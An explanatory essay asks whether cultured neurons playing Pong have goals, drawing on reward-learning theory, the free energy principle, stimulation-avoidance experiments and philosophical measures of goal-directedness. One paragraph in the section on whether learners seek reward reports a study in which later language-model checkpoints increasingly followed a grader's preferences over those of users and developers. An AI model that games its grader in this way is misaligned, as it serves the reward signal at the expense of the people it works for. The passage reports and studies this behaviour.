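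Bowling and colleagues also distinguish two possible owners of a goal. In the subjective case, the learner has the preference, and the reward can be worked out from what the learner observes. In the objective case, a designer has the preference and may observe much more than the learner does. ("Objective" here does not mean unbiased.) Pong is plainly the designer's goal, because the researchers' preference is about balls and paddles, while the cells receive only pulses. If the cells had a goal of their own, it would have to be about what reaches them.

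### Whether a learner seeks its reward

Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it is usually a mistake to assume that a learner wants its reward. People may assume this because they want rewards themselves, and may assume for the same reason that the cultures wanted the regular pulses.

Turner is mainly concerned with programs whose training strengthens whatever led to reward, and which have no built-in planner that predicts reward. For example, a trainer might press a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. While the robot is doing this, its computations are about the trash, so the button press strengthens those computations. If the robot later worked out that the button changes it in this way, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because its training never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button.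 Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", which sounds much less like something to want.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce learners that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a program gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours seeking the object and seeking red things as much as seeking reward. Turner also gives the example of evolution, which selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals that care about passing on genes as such.

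Several researchers thought Turner had gone too far. Paul Christiano replied that if a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. Steve Byrnes argued for a weaker conclusion than Turner's, that a learner won't *necessarily* seek reward. When reward and completing the task have always occurred together, a learner may come to want either or both. *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that training by reward can produce an inner planner that pursues reward, although the training algorithm has no concept of reward.

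Recent evidence supports the critics, at least for some programs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the program that grades the model's work preferred one style of code and the model's users or developers preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how far each copy's code followed the grader's preference. When they repeated this with versions from different stages of one training run, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did. They also mention an older case with a third outcome, in which a program rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

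A learner can end up pursuing its reward, the intended task, or something that merely went along with both, and the specification alone doesn't show which. The critics don't dispute this part of Turner's argument, which is the part that matters for the dish. An experimenter can train a culture by the rule "return the ball" without the culture containing that rule afterwards. Training might leave only connections that tend to move the paddle the right way, and nothing that represents a hit or the pulses that follow one.

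The evidence that some language models seek reward doesn't apply to cultured neurons. Those models had learned descriptions of what a grader wants and acted on them, and nobody knows how to give a culture such a description. Kagan makes a related point in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, comparing asking whether the cells like a game to asking whether a computer likes its reward function.

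Reward might still be a culture's goal in a simpler sense. *Two notions of a goal*, a reply to Turner, distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim at, from success metrics, which the agent uses to tell how valuable a state is. For someone eating ice cream, the target state is eating it, and the success metric is the value that a reward signal in the brain conveys. The essay holds that reward is a success metric, and any agent that keeps learning while it acts needs one to decide when to stick with what works and when to try something new. A culture does keep changing while it plays Pong, but the argument applies only to learners that weigh those options against each other, and the Pong results don't show that cultures do.

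Turner also offers a behavioural test that could be adapted to cultured neurons. In this test, an agent is a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. An experimenter could add a shortcut to Pong, so that holding the paddle against the bottom wall also brought the regular pulses and prevented the random ones. If trained cultures drifted to the wall and stayed there, hitting the ball was never their goal. They would look more like systems that seek a kind of input, although the experimenter would have to rule out that they had got stuck.

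### What could play the part of the food

The main reply to the experimenter's view comes from animal training. On StarTalk's *Synthetic Biological Intelligence with Brett Kagan*, Kagan compares measuring the cultures' learning to training a cat or a dog, where what matters is whether it sits next time, not what is going on in its head. That's a sensible way to measure learning. But the dog, like the rat at the lever, has a goal of its own. It sits because it wants the biscuit. Showing that Kagan's team wrote every rule of Pong therefore doesn't settle whether the cells also had a goal.

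People are so sure that the biscuit is the dog's own goal because the dog wanted food before the trainer arrived, will learn quite different tricks for the same biscuit, and will skip the trick and take the food if someone leaves the bag open. It may also lose interest after a large meal. Sitting has none of these features for the dog. Anything proposed as a culture's own goal should have at least some of them.

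The nutrient fluid keeps the cells alive, but it reaches a culture whether it plays well or badly, so it can't explain why play improved. In the forum thread, a contributor called apokrisis argued that a real reward would mean feeding the cells when they succeeded, not sending them an orderly burst of electricity. An experimenter could make the supply of fluid depend on hits. That would give the cells something to lose, but a slow change in nutrition would still need some way to affect the synapses behind a particular paddle movement. In animals, the body and brain evolved to make that connection through hunger.

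Another possibility is to add a dopamine system to the culture, but this would reveal little about whether the culture has goals. If Turner is right about reward, dopamine changes what a dog does after it gets a biscuit, but the dog wants the biscuit, not the dopamine. A culture with dopamine might likewise learn better without wanting anything.

That leaves the pulses, the only thing that both depended on how well the cultures played and reached the cells. The culture changed in a way that brought more of one kind of pulse and fewer of another, but calling the pulses a reward on that basis runs into an old problem, which Banno raises. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour partly by aversive stimulation, but if "aversive" just means whatever an animal avoids, then saying that the animal avoids something because it is aversive explains nothing. To avoid this circularity, researchers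 need a reason, independent of how the cultures play, to expect neurons to favour some pulses over others.

If regular pulses work for a culture as biscuits do for the dog, they should teach it the swapped game as well as the original one, and it should take a shortcut to them when one is available. Their effect might also depend on how many the culture has recently received. The Pong experiment tested none of this. However, its designers had an independent reason for choosing regular pulses, since active inference predicts that neurons will act to make their input more predictable, whatever game the pulses come from.

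## The view that neurons seek predictable input

Kagan and colleagues chose regular pulses for hits and random ones for misses to test the theory that neurons aim to keep their input close to what they expect, even before anyone gives them a game. On this theory, playing Pong would be a means to that end.

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London who co-wrote the Pong study, developed most of the theory. Its most general part, the free energy principle, is the claim that any system that organises itself and stays distinct from its surroundings tends to minimise a quantity called variational free energy. Active inference applies the principle to systems that act. Such a system can close the gap between what it expects and what it receives by changing its expectations or by acting to change what it receives. Someone who expects sweet tea and gets bitter tea can learn that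 this café leaves out the sugar, or can add some.

A culture that receives pulses but cannot affect them can only adjust its expectations. In a closed loop, it can also change what it receives. Kagan and colleagues predicted that the cells in such a loop would come to avoid activity that led to unpredictable input.

### Surprise and free energy

In the technical sense used here, the surprise of an input o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the system's model gives to that input. An input with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0, one with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Surprise depends on the model as well as the input, so the same pulse can have a higher surprise for one network than for another.

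To work out p(o), the system would have to add up the probability of the input under every hidden cause s that could have produced it. There are usually far too many causes for that. The theory therefore supposes that the system keeps a guess, q(s), about how probable each cause is, and it defines variational free energy as

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

where E_q means the average over causes, weighted by the guess. The system can calculate this from its guess and its model. Since p(o, s) = p(s | o) p(o), the same quantity is

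F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

The last term is the surprise. The other term measures how far the guess is from the correct probabilities of the causes given the input. It is zero if the guess is exactly right and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise.

For example, suppose a network's model treats "ball above" and "ball below" as equally likely, and gives a pulse at one electrode a probability of 0.8 if the ball is above and 0.2 if it is below. The pulse's overall probability is 0.5, so if it arrives, its surprise is 0.69. If the network then still assigns the two positions equal probability, its free energy is 0.92. If it updates to the correct probability of 0.8 for "above", its free energy falls to 0.69. No other estimate can lower it further, so the network would have to change its model or get different input.

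### How a preference becomes a probability

This free energy concerns input that has already arrived. To choose between actions, a system has to compare inputs that haven't arrived yet, and active inference uses a second quantity for this, the expected free energy. It depends on a probability distribution p*(o) over future input, which gives a high probability to whatever the system prefers. A fish's distribution would give a very high probability to being in water, and the fish acts to make this come true. The expected free energy of an action a is

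G(a) = E[−ln p*(o)] − expected information gain

where the average is over the inputs that might follow a. The first term is the average surprise relative to the system's preferences. The second gives credit to actions from which the system expects to learn something about hidden causes.

Suppose a culture can move the paddle up or down, and then receives either regular or random pulses. Its distribution p* gives regular pulses a probability of 0.9 and random ones 0.1, so their surprises are 0.11 and 2.30. Moving up brings regular pulses 80 per cent of the time, and moving down 30 per cent. Assume neither action would teach the culture anything, so the second term is zero.

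- Up: 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.55
- Down: 0.3 × 0.11 + 0.7 × 2.30 = 1.64

The culture should move up. If p* gave 0.9 to the random pulses instead, it should move down, and if p* gave 0.5 to each, both actions would score 0.69 and the culture would have no reason to choose either. The culture's goal, if it has one, is therefore in p*. The mathematics allows any p*, so it can represent a preference for random pulses as easily as one for regular pulses, much as an economist can write down a utility function for any taste.

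The example also shows that "predictable" can mean either easy to forecast or probable under p*. If moving down brought random pulses every time, the culture could forecast with certainty which kind of feedback was coming, but moving down would score 2.30, worse than before. The Pong experiment relied on the first meaning. Its designers chose random pulses because neurons couldn't forecast their places and times, and they didn't measure what the cultures preferred.

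### What the entropy measurements showed

Kagan and colleagues could not observe free energy in the dish. As a stand-in, they used the entropy of the cells' activity, which measures how uncertain it is whether a spike will occur. They divided the recording electrodes into 18 blocks of 50 neighbours, and for each block and each tenth of a second they calculated

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

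where p is the probability that a spike is present. H is 0 if a spike is certain or impossible, and reaches its maximum of 1 if the chances are even.

They predicted that entropy would fall while the cultures learned to play and rise after the random pulses that followed a miss. In the main experiment, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after random pulses (p = 2 × 10⁻⁶). Entropy did not change at the corresponding times in rest sessions, when the cells received no pulses.

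The second result matches its prediction well. The first tests its prediction less directly, because the prediction was about learning but the experiment compared play with rest. Cultures at rest received no stimulation, so the pulses during play might lower the entropy of a culture's activity even if it learns nothing. A closer test would be whether entropy falls over a session as the score rises.

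The measure also doesn't closely match the theory. The theory is about surprise in the input, but Kagan and colleagues measured the cells' response to it. They acknowledge that the entropy of the input and the entropy of the response need not change together. H ignores the order of events, so a site that fired in every other time bin would get the maximum score, although its activity would be perfectly predictable. Since free energy is an upper bound on surprise, a fall in average surprise doesn't show that free energy fell too.

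The results from the Silent condition, in which a miss switched off all stimulation for a while, fit this view poorly. Silence is easy to predict, but entropy per spike still rose after it and ended up higher than after random pulses. This suggests that unpredictable input is not the only thing that makes the cells' activity more uncertain. The cultures also learned less from silence than from random pulses, which is hard to explain if the cells simply learn to avoid whatever raises their entropy.

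Kagan and colleagues reply that a miss was still followed by uncertainty in the Silent condition, because the ball restarted in a random direction. On this reading, the theory would predict the order of the three conditions: the cultures learned most with random pulses and a random restart, less with a random restart alone, and nothing without a restart. The researchers also say that minimising entropy alone may be too simple an account of adaptive behaviour, because active inference is about the free energy a system expects to follow from its actions. They call the results supportive but not conclusive.

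The high figure after silence may only reflect a lower firing rate. For this comparison, the main paper divides entropy by the number of spikes, which tends to give quieter cultures higher values. If a site goes from firing in 10 per cent of time bins to firing in 5 per cent, its entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.29, but its entropy per spike rises from 4.7 to 5.7. Cells probably fire less when the pulses stop, so the figure could rise even if the silence caused no surprise. The rise after random pulses is more robust because it appeared both with and without the division, and a change in firing rate alone would usually move the two measures in opposite directions.

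### Cultures that receive input but cannot act

Takuya Isomura, who was cautious about the theory's explanation of the Pong result, has tested the free energy principle in cultures whose activity changes nothing outside the dish. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues stimulated cortical cells from rat embryos through 32 electrodes. A computer switched two hidden sources on or off at random. Half of the electrodes copied the first source 75 per cent of the time and the second source 25 per cent of the time, and the other half did the reverse. Telling the sources apart is like separating the voices of two people talking at once at a noisy party.

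Across 100 sessions, each with 256 seconds of stimulation, some neurons came to fire mainly when the first source was on, and others when the second was on. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in plasticity reduced the change. The group's earlier paper, *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, had reported the same kind of separation. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) had compared such responses with those of an ideal statistical observer.

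Isomura and colleagues took the new step of forecasting how the connections between the neurons would change. They first fitted a simple mathematical network to the responses from the first ten sessions. Such a network minimises a quantity with the same form as variational free energy. The firing of the neurons corresponds to the guess about the sources, and the strengths of the connections correspond to the model of how the sources produce pulses. The team then calculated how the connections should change if free energy kept falling, without using any data from the later sessions. The forecast connection strengths differed from those estimated later by less than 4 per cent, and the forecast captured more than 80 per cent of the responses in session 100.

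They also changed how easily the neurons fired, using diazepam, which strengthens inhibition, and bicuculline, which blocks it. Both drugs disrupted the learning. In the mathematical network, the firing threshold represents how probable a source is before any pulse arrives. When the team set this probability to 0.2 or 0.8 instead of the true 0.5, the mathematical network failed in much the same way.

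Forecasting 90 sessions from ten is impressive, and a much harder test than describing data after the fact. But the result supports the free energy principle and ordinary neuroscience about equally, because the equation that made the forecast is also a rule for plasticity, in which neurons that fire together strengthen their connections while another process keeps activity in balance. Someone could write down the same rule and make the same forecast without knowing about free energy. The connection strengths are also partly a product of the theory, because the team estimated them with the same network model instead of measuring synapses.

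The bigger limitation for the question of goals is that the cells' activity didn't affect the pulses, so the cells could only adjust to their input. The experiment is good evidence that cultures pick up the statistical structure of their input, but not that they act to change it.

### Learning by avoiding stimulation

Another explanation does not assume that neurons have expectations. In *Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons*, Shahaf and Marom (2001) stimulated one site in a culture of rat neurons about once every one to three seconds. They chose a response in advance, such as activity at another site about 50 milliseconds after the pulse. As soon as the response appeared, they stopped the stimulation for five minutes. After repeated cycles, the pulse produced the response directly, although the response had only ever led to a pause in stimulation.

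The effect is real but unreliable. *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* (le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten, 2010) reports ten completed experiments that repeated the procedure. In five, the number of pulses needed fell for about 14 cycles, rose again around the twentieth, and then settled at a low level. In three it was low almost from the start, and in two it fluctuated without a trend. On average, the number fell significantly. Over about five hours, the training also changed the connections roughly twice as much as pulses at randomly chosen sites did.

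Marom and Shahaf explained their result by saying that stimulation moves a network through different configurations of connections, and that removing the stimulation freezes the current one. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, found two problems with this explanation. If removing the stimulation freezes a good configuration, one cycle of stimulation and removal should be enough. And if stimulation changes the connections, the next cycle should undo what the last one achieved.

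Their own explanation uses only the timing rule that Bi and Poo measured. In this explanation, neuron A receives the stimulation and connects to neuron B, whose firing affects the world.

1. A pulse makes A fire, and B fires a few milliseconds later. The connection from A to B strengthens.
2. If B's firing stops the stimulation, A has no further pulse to make it fire. Nothing follows to weaken the connection, so it stays stronger, and next time A is more likely to set off B.
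3. If B's firing starts the stimulation instead, A fires just after B. The connection weakens, and A becomes less likely to set off B.
4. If B's firing makes no difference, A fires both before and after B, and the two changes work against each other.

The network ends up doing more of whatever stops stimulation and less of whatever starts it, although no part of it predicts anything or receives a reward.

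Sinapayen and colleagues showed this in simulations. In 18 of 20 runs, a network of 100 neurons learned to end the stimulation by activating one zone while another stayed quiet. The researchers then connected a network to a simulated robot whose sensors stimulated the network near walls. By the end, the robot spent 43 per cent of its time near a wall, compared with 64 per cent when stimulation was constant regardless of the walls. The principle failed when the whole network fired in synchronised bursts, because the timing rule couldn't isolate the neuron that made the difference.

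*Neural Autopoiesis* (Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues, 2020) also provides some evidence from living cells. The study used cultures of 47 to 110 rat cells, small enough to record from individual neurons. It reports that when a culture could not learn an action that stopped the stimulation, its response to the pulses gradually shrank, as if it were learning to ignore them. The researchers reproduced this in simulated networks by making the weakening half of the timing rule stronger or longer-lasting than the strengthening half. When A fires both before and after B, the connection then weakens overall, and the input has less effect on the network.

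However, this explanation does not easily fit the timing of the experiments with living cultures. The rule works over about 20 milliseconds, and the simulated stimulation arrived every millisecond, so stopping it changed at once which spikes followed B's. Shahaf and Marom's pulses were one to three seconds apart. Removing the next pulse changes nothing within 20 milliseconds of B's firing, so the rule would need activity that lasts much longer, such as spikes that keep circulating through the network. The pulses that signalled the ball's position to the Pong cultures were also at least 25 milliseconds apart.

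### Feedback that would separate the two explanations

In both explanations, a culture changes its behaviour because of how that behaviour affects its input, but the two lead to different predictions for some kinds of feedback. Shahaf and Marom's experiment favours the avoidance explanation. Their pulses came at a steady rate to a single place, so a network that had learned the pattern could predict them nearly as well as it could predict silence. Removing the pulses would greatly reduce the network's input while making it only slightly more predictable.

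Results from the Silent condition in Pong favour the view that neurons seek predictable input over the view that they avoid stimulation. A miss in this condition stopped all stimulation, so a culture that learned to avoid stimulation should have learned to miss. The scores show no sign of this, and the cultures played better than those that received no feedback.

With the standard Pong feedback, it is harder to say whether a hit or a miss led to more stimulation. The pulses after a hit came faster, but those after a miss were stronger, went on for much longer, and were followed by silence.

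Two other feedback rules would give clearer answers, and the table sets them beside the ones that Kagan and colleagues used.

| After a hit | After a miss | If cells seek predictable input | If cells avoid stimulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pulses | Strong random pulses, silence, random restart | Play improves | Unclear | Play improved |
| Nothing special | Silence, random restart | Play improves, but less | Play gets worse | No significant improvement, but better play than with no feedback |
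| Random pulses | The same number of pulses at the same voltage, in a fixed sequence | Play gets worse | No change | Not in the study |
| Silence, then a fixed restart | Regular pulses, then the same fixed restart | Little change | Play improves | Not in the study |

The rule in the third row is more important to test, because hits and misses would then differ only in how predictable the pulses are. If the cultures learned to miss, the result would be very hard to explain by the amount of stimulation.

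It's possible that neither explanation is right for all cultures. Kagan and colleagues note that feedback works only if it changes the input in a way the cells can link to what they were just doing. Perhaps several kinds of change can do this, and the cells have no single aim.

### The dark room

If a creature wanted only predictable input, it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Animals don't do this, or at least not for long, because they get hungry and explore. Sinapayen and colleagues accept that the problem affects their principle as well as Friston's, since a network can avoid stimulation by cutting off every source of it. The small cultures that stopped responding to pulses they couldn't control may be an example.

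Supporters of active inference have a good reply, which uses both terms of expected free energy. An animal's p* assigns a very low probability to being starved and alone in the dark, so the room becomes more surprising, in the technical sense, the longer the animal stays. The preferences in p* evolved because animals that did not avoid starvation left no descendants. An animal that stays put also learns nothing, so the information gain term does not favor staying.

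The reply works for animals, but it makes the Pong result harder to use. Once p* can favour food, company or a good puzzle, the theory becomes that neurons seek whatever input p* favours, rather than predictable input. Applying it to a culture then requires specifying what the culture's p* contains. Cortical cells evolved to work inside a brain, and cultures of them have never undergone selection for how they respond to electrical pulses.

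A culture's expectations could also come from its own history. These cells have spent weeks or months with almost no input from outside. If they expect more of the same, they should expect silence, and the silence after a miss should be the predictable input they seek. A supporter could answer that a few minutes of play change the cells' expectations enough to make a sudden silence surprising, which would fit the rise in entropy in the Silent condition. But if supporters can choose the expectations to fit the result, the expectations don't explain it.

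### Whether a simpler account is enough

The regular and random pulses also differed in voltage, rate and duration. Neurons respond to all three whether or not they can predict the pulses, so any of these differences could have caused the effect.

Kagan and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism behind the free energy account. Rapid firing tends to strengthen connections, so the burst of pulses after a hit may stabilise the connections in use, while the random pulses after a miss may disrupt them. A network that is disrupted after each miss and left alone, or even reinforced, after each hit will spend more and more of its time in arrangements that produce hits. If this mechanism is enough to produce the result, it isn't clear what the free energy account adds.

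One answer is that Friston's theory adds a manageable description. A culture in the Pong experiment started with up to a million cells, and nobody can predict its behaviour by simulating every synapse. In a brain, researchers can fall back on known regions and pathways, but a flat culture has hardly any. So they need a more abstract theory, and a theory of how systems act on their expectations is at least a candidate. Learning by stimulation avoidance weakens this argument because it also avoids simulating every synapse. It uses one rule about pairs of neurons to make predictions about whole networks, and some of those predictions differ from Friston's.

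Predictability could still turn out to matter. If the cultures learned from pulses that differed only in their order, voltage and rate could not explain the learning, and there would be good reason to consider a theory about expectations. Until then, the shaking-up account shows how little a system needs to look as though it is seeking something. Sand has no goals, but on a vibrating metal plate it collects along the lines where the plate stays still, because grains that land anywhere else get thrown about until they land there too.

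### A principle that applies to everything

Some supporters of the free energy principle would accept that it applies to the sand. Kagan and colleagues write that the principle holds for any self-organising system that is separate from its environment, at every scale of space and time. That breadth is part of its appeal, but if everything that lasts minimises free energy, then minimising it can't distinguish a culture from things that have no goals.

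The kidney cells on the Pong study's control chips were alive, maintained themselves, and each had a membrane separating it from its surroundings, so the principle should apply to them as much as to neurons. But they didn't improve at Pong. The difference must come from something that neurons have and kidney cells lack, such as spikes and synapses that change with use, and the general principle doesn't identify what that is.

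Isomura and colleagues take seriously a related objection, that the principle is irrefutable because it can describe any biological data. They reply that a specific application can still fail, because researchers who commit to a particular model of a particular network can predict what the network will do next and be wrong. Their own forecast was off by 4 per cent, but it could have been off by 40. This is a fair defence of the research, and it means that the model, rather than the principle, needs the evidence. The Pong study had no such model, and Kagan and colleagues list work with one as a future task.

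The same approach could address the risk of circularity in claims about what a culture prefers. Isomura's method estimates a network's expectations from its responses to pulses it can't control, before it plays any game. An experimenter could then use the estimate to predict which of two patterns of pulses, matched for number, voltage and rate, the culture will learn to bring about. If such predictions came true across many cultures and several games, there would be a serious case that predictable input reinforces a culture's behavior as food reinforces a rat's lever-pressing.

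## The view that having a goal is a matter of control and degree

Supporters of the control view say that a system has a goal if it steers towards some outcome and corrects for whatever pushes it off course. It can do this well or badly, and it needn't feel or understand anything. A critic could object that even if predictable input does reinforce a culture's behaviour, this is only a mechanism. Supporters agree that it's a mechanism but don't think that rules out having a goal.

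Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that philosophers in this tradition tend to treat a designer's intentions as neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a goal. A system that came about by accident could have a goal, and a homing weapon could be organised to kill people its designer meant to spare.

### Purpose as the correction of errors

The classic statement of the view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of a wartime attempt to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

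Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, such as contact with a target. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense, even though somebody designed the clock for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed at any final condition. The behaviour of a torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful. The torpedo uses signals from the ship to detect how far off course it is and turns to reduce the error, a process engineers call negative feedback.

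A system can have this kind of feedback and still miss its target. If a machine overshoots and then corrects too hard, it swings further each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. These patients obviously want to drink, but their hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

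In Pong, the encoder sends the cells the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is an error signal in this sense. If a pulse for "above" makes the paddle more likely to rise, the error shrinks, and the loop has negative feedback even if no connection between neurons changes. The pulses after hits and misses can, at most, change how the cells respond to the error.

By the 1943 definition, even slightly skilled play is purposeful in a simple way. Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish an amoeba, which just follows a source, from a cat, which runs to where the mouse will be. A paddle can play Pong well by following the ball, and nothing in the results suggests that the cultures did more.

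### Persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, used two marks of goal-directedness. A system shows persistence if it stays on course for an outcome by compensating for disturbances within some range. It shows plasticity if it can reach the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Plasticity in this sense describes behaviour and doesn't require any change in synapses. In Tugby's example, a falcon shows both marks, because it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight when the prey moves.

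Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both marks into measurements. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the number of moves in total, and R is the probability that a random move would be towards the goal. Suppose a culture's paddle moves towards the ball in 550 of 1,000 moves, when chance would give 500. Its persistence is then (0.55 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.1, on a scale where perfect pursuit scores 1. For plasticity, they measure how much longer the route becomes as the starting distance increases. A system that always goes straight to its goal scores 1 on this measure too.

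Lee and McShea tested measures of persistence and plasticity on bacteria swimming towards a chemical and on a person feeling for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The bacteria had a persistence of about 0.04 along most of the channel, which means that only about 52 per cent of their moves were in the right direction. The person's persistence was between 0.08 and 0.47 at most distances. But the bacteria scored higher on plasticity, with 0.71 and 0.50 for two finishing lines, against 0.18 for the person. Lee and McShea warn against ranking the two because the set-ups were so different, but they conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two parts, which can vary separately.

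Biologists readily call these bacteria goal-directed, although their bias towards the food is slight. So the small improvement in Pong doesn't by itself settle whether a culture has a goal. The measures can't settle it either, because they are meant for systems already agreed to be goal-directed, and there is no score above which a system qualifies. The measures also require a system's tendencies to stay the same during measurement, so an experimenter would have to score early and late play separately.

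Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, add the unusual claim that a system's guidance always comes from a structure surrounding it, which they call a field, even when genes or human intentions seem to supply the guidance from inside. A torpedo can't steer without its electronics, for example, but only the sound spreading from the ship determines which way it turns.

If this theory is right, a culture's dependence on the encoder for direction doesn't count against its having a goal, because a moth depends on a lamp in the same way. But the theory also makes it harder to attribute the goal to the cells, because the paddle moves towards the ball and the cells are more like a torpedo's electronics.

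### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to say a system has goals to the extent that treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. Treating it this way, which he called the intentional stance, means assuming it has beliefs and desires and expecting it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. One alternative is the physical stance, in which an observer predicts the system's behaviour from its physical make-up.

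*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers. The description "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter and lets us predict a lot of its behavior.

Saying that a culture "wants to hit the ball" is much less useful for predicting what it will do. Cultures miss about half the balls, so somebody who knew only the hit rate of a randomly moving paddle could predict nearly as well whether a culture will hit the next ball. The physical stance isn't much use either, because a culture has too many neurons to simulate. A sensible observer would probably base predictions on the culture's past scores.

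MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much assuming a goal improves predictions of behaviour. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They fit a model of a cheese-seeking mouse to its behaviour, including its level of skill, and compare the model's predictions with those of a coin toss. The score is the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the model and the coin toss give to the mouse's choice. This mouse scores 0.19, and one that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69.

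By the same calculation, a paddle that moves towards the ball 55 per cent of the time scores only about 0.005. But if the moves are independent, 1,000 of them would typically favour the ball-seeking model over the coin by about 150 to 1. An observer could then be nearly certain that the culture pursues the ball, though only to a very small degree.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. The cultures that learned to tell two hidden sources apart had no effect on their input, so they would score zero for any goal concerning it.

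Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how cells cooperate to build bodies, also treats having a goal as a matter of degree. In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation between Douglas Brash, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, he describes a continuum from two magnets trying to get together to Romeo and Juliet trying to get together. A magnet that meets a barrier presses against it, whereas Romeo finds a way around. Levin doesn't think anyone can place a system on this continuum by watching it without also getting in its way to see what it does. His group did this with tadpoles by starting their organs in the wrong positions, and the organs still reached the right places by unusual paths.

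Levin also compares goals by how far they reach in space and time. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it now, while a person may plant trees for their grandchildren. Small goals can also add up to something larger. In the podcast, Levin describes simulated cells that only try to get more food but together form a pattern like the French flag.

If a culture has a goal, that goal covers only a small space and a short time. The only conditions that affect the cells are on a chip a few millimetres across, and the results of a paddle movement arrive within seconds. The culture's place on the continuum from magnets to Romeo is unknown, because the Pong team didn't test how it responds to obstacles.

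### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. The observer considers two groups of hypotheses. "Device" hypotheses are rules that give the system's next action from what it has received and done so far. "Agent" hypotheses name a goal and predict that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it, with some rate of error. If the observer starts out thinking the two groups equally likely, then

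P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A and D are the probabilities that the agent and device hypotheses gave to the behaviour that was then observed.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path favoured an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, its path still favoured an agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1, because its arrival was hard to explain unless it was heading for the balloon. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall came out as a device, even though it might seem to want to avoid walls, because "if there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts its path better than any of the goals they considered. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tried the method only in small grid worlds.

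The same reasoning applies to Pong. In an invented example, a trained culture faces 200 balls and hits 102. One hypothesis is that it is trying to hit the ball and has enough skill to hit 51 per cent. Another is that the paddle moves at random and hits 45 per cent. If each ball is independent of the others, the first hypothesis makes this result more probable by a factor of

(0.51/0.45)¹⁰² × (0.49/0.55)⁹⁸ ≈ 4.2

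The result favours the goal hypothesis over chance by about 4 to 1. That ratio is generous, because 51 per cent is the rate that fits the data best. If the goal hypothesis had treated every hit rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the result would have favoured chance by nearly 3 to 1. The observer needs a reason to predict a rate near 51 per cent beforehand, such as the results of the culture's earlier sessions.

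A third hypothesis is that the culture has only a fixed reflex, in which a pulse for "above" produces slightly more spikes in the "up" region. If this reflex also hits 51 per cent of balls, the 102 hits are exactly as probable under the reflex hypothesis as under the goal hypothesis. They therefore don't favour either one, and a million more balls at the same rate wouldn't change that. MacDermott and colleagues' score can't distinguish the two either, because it compares the system with random choice, and a reflex that makes the same moves as a goal-seeker gets the same score.

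### What would separate a reflex from a goal

Pushing the paddle wouldn't distinguish a goal from a fixed reflex, because a fixed reflex can also show persistence. If an experimenter drags the paddle down, the ball is then above it, and the reflex brings the paddle back up.

Swapping the "up" and "down" regions would be a better test. A fixed reflex that had added six hits per hundred balls would now prevent about six, so the hit rate would drop to about 39 per cent and stay there, whereas a culture pursuing hits should recover. Suppose that, after some time to adjust, the culture again hits 102 of 200 balls. That result would be about 360 times as likely if the culture were pursuing hits as if it had a fixed reflex.

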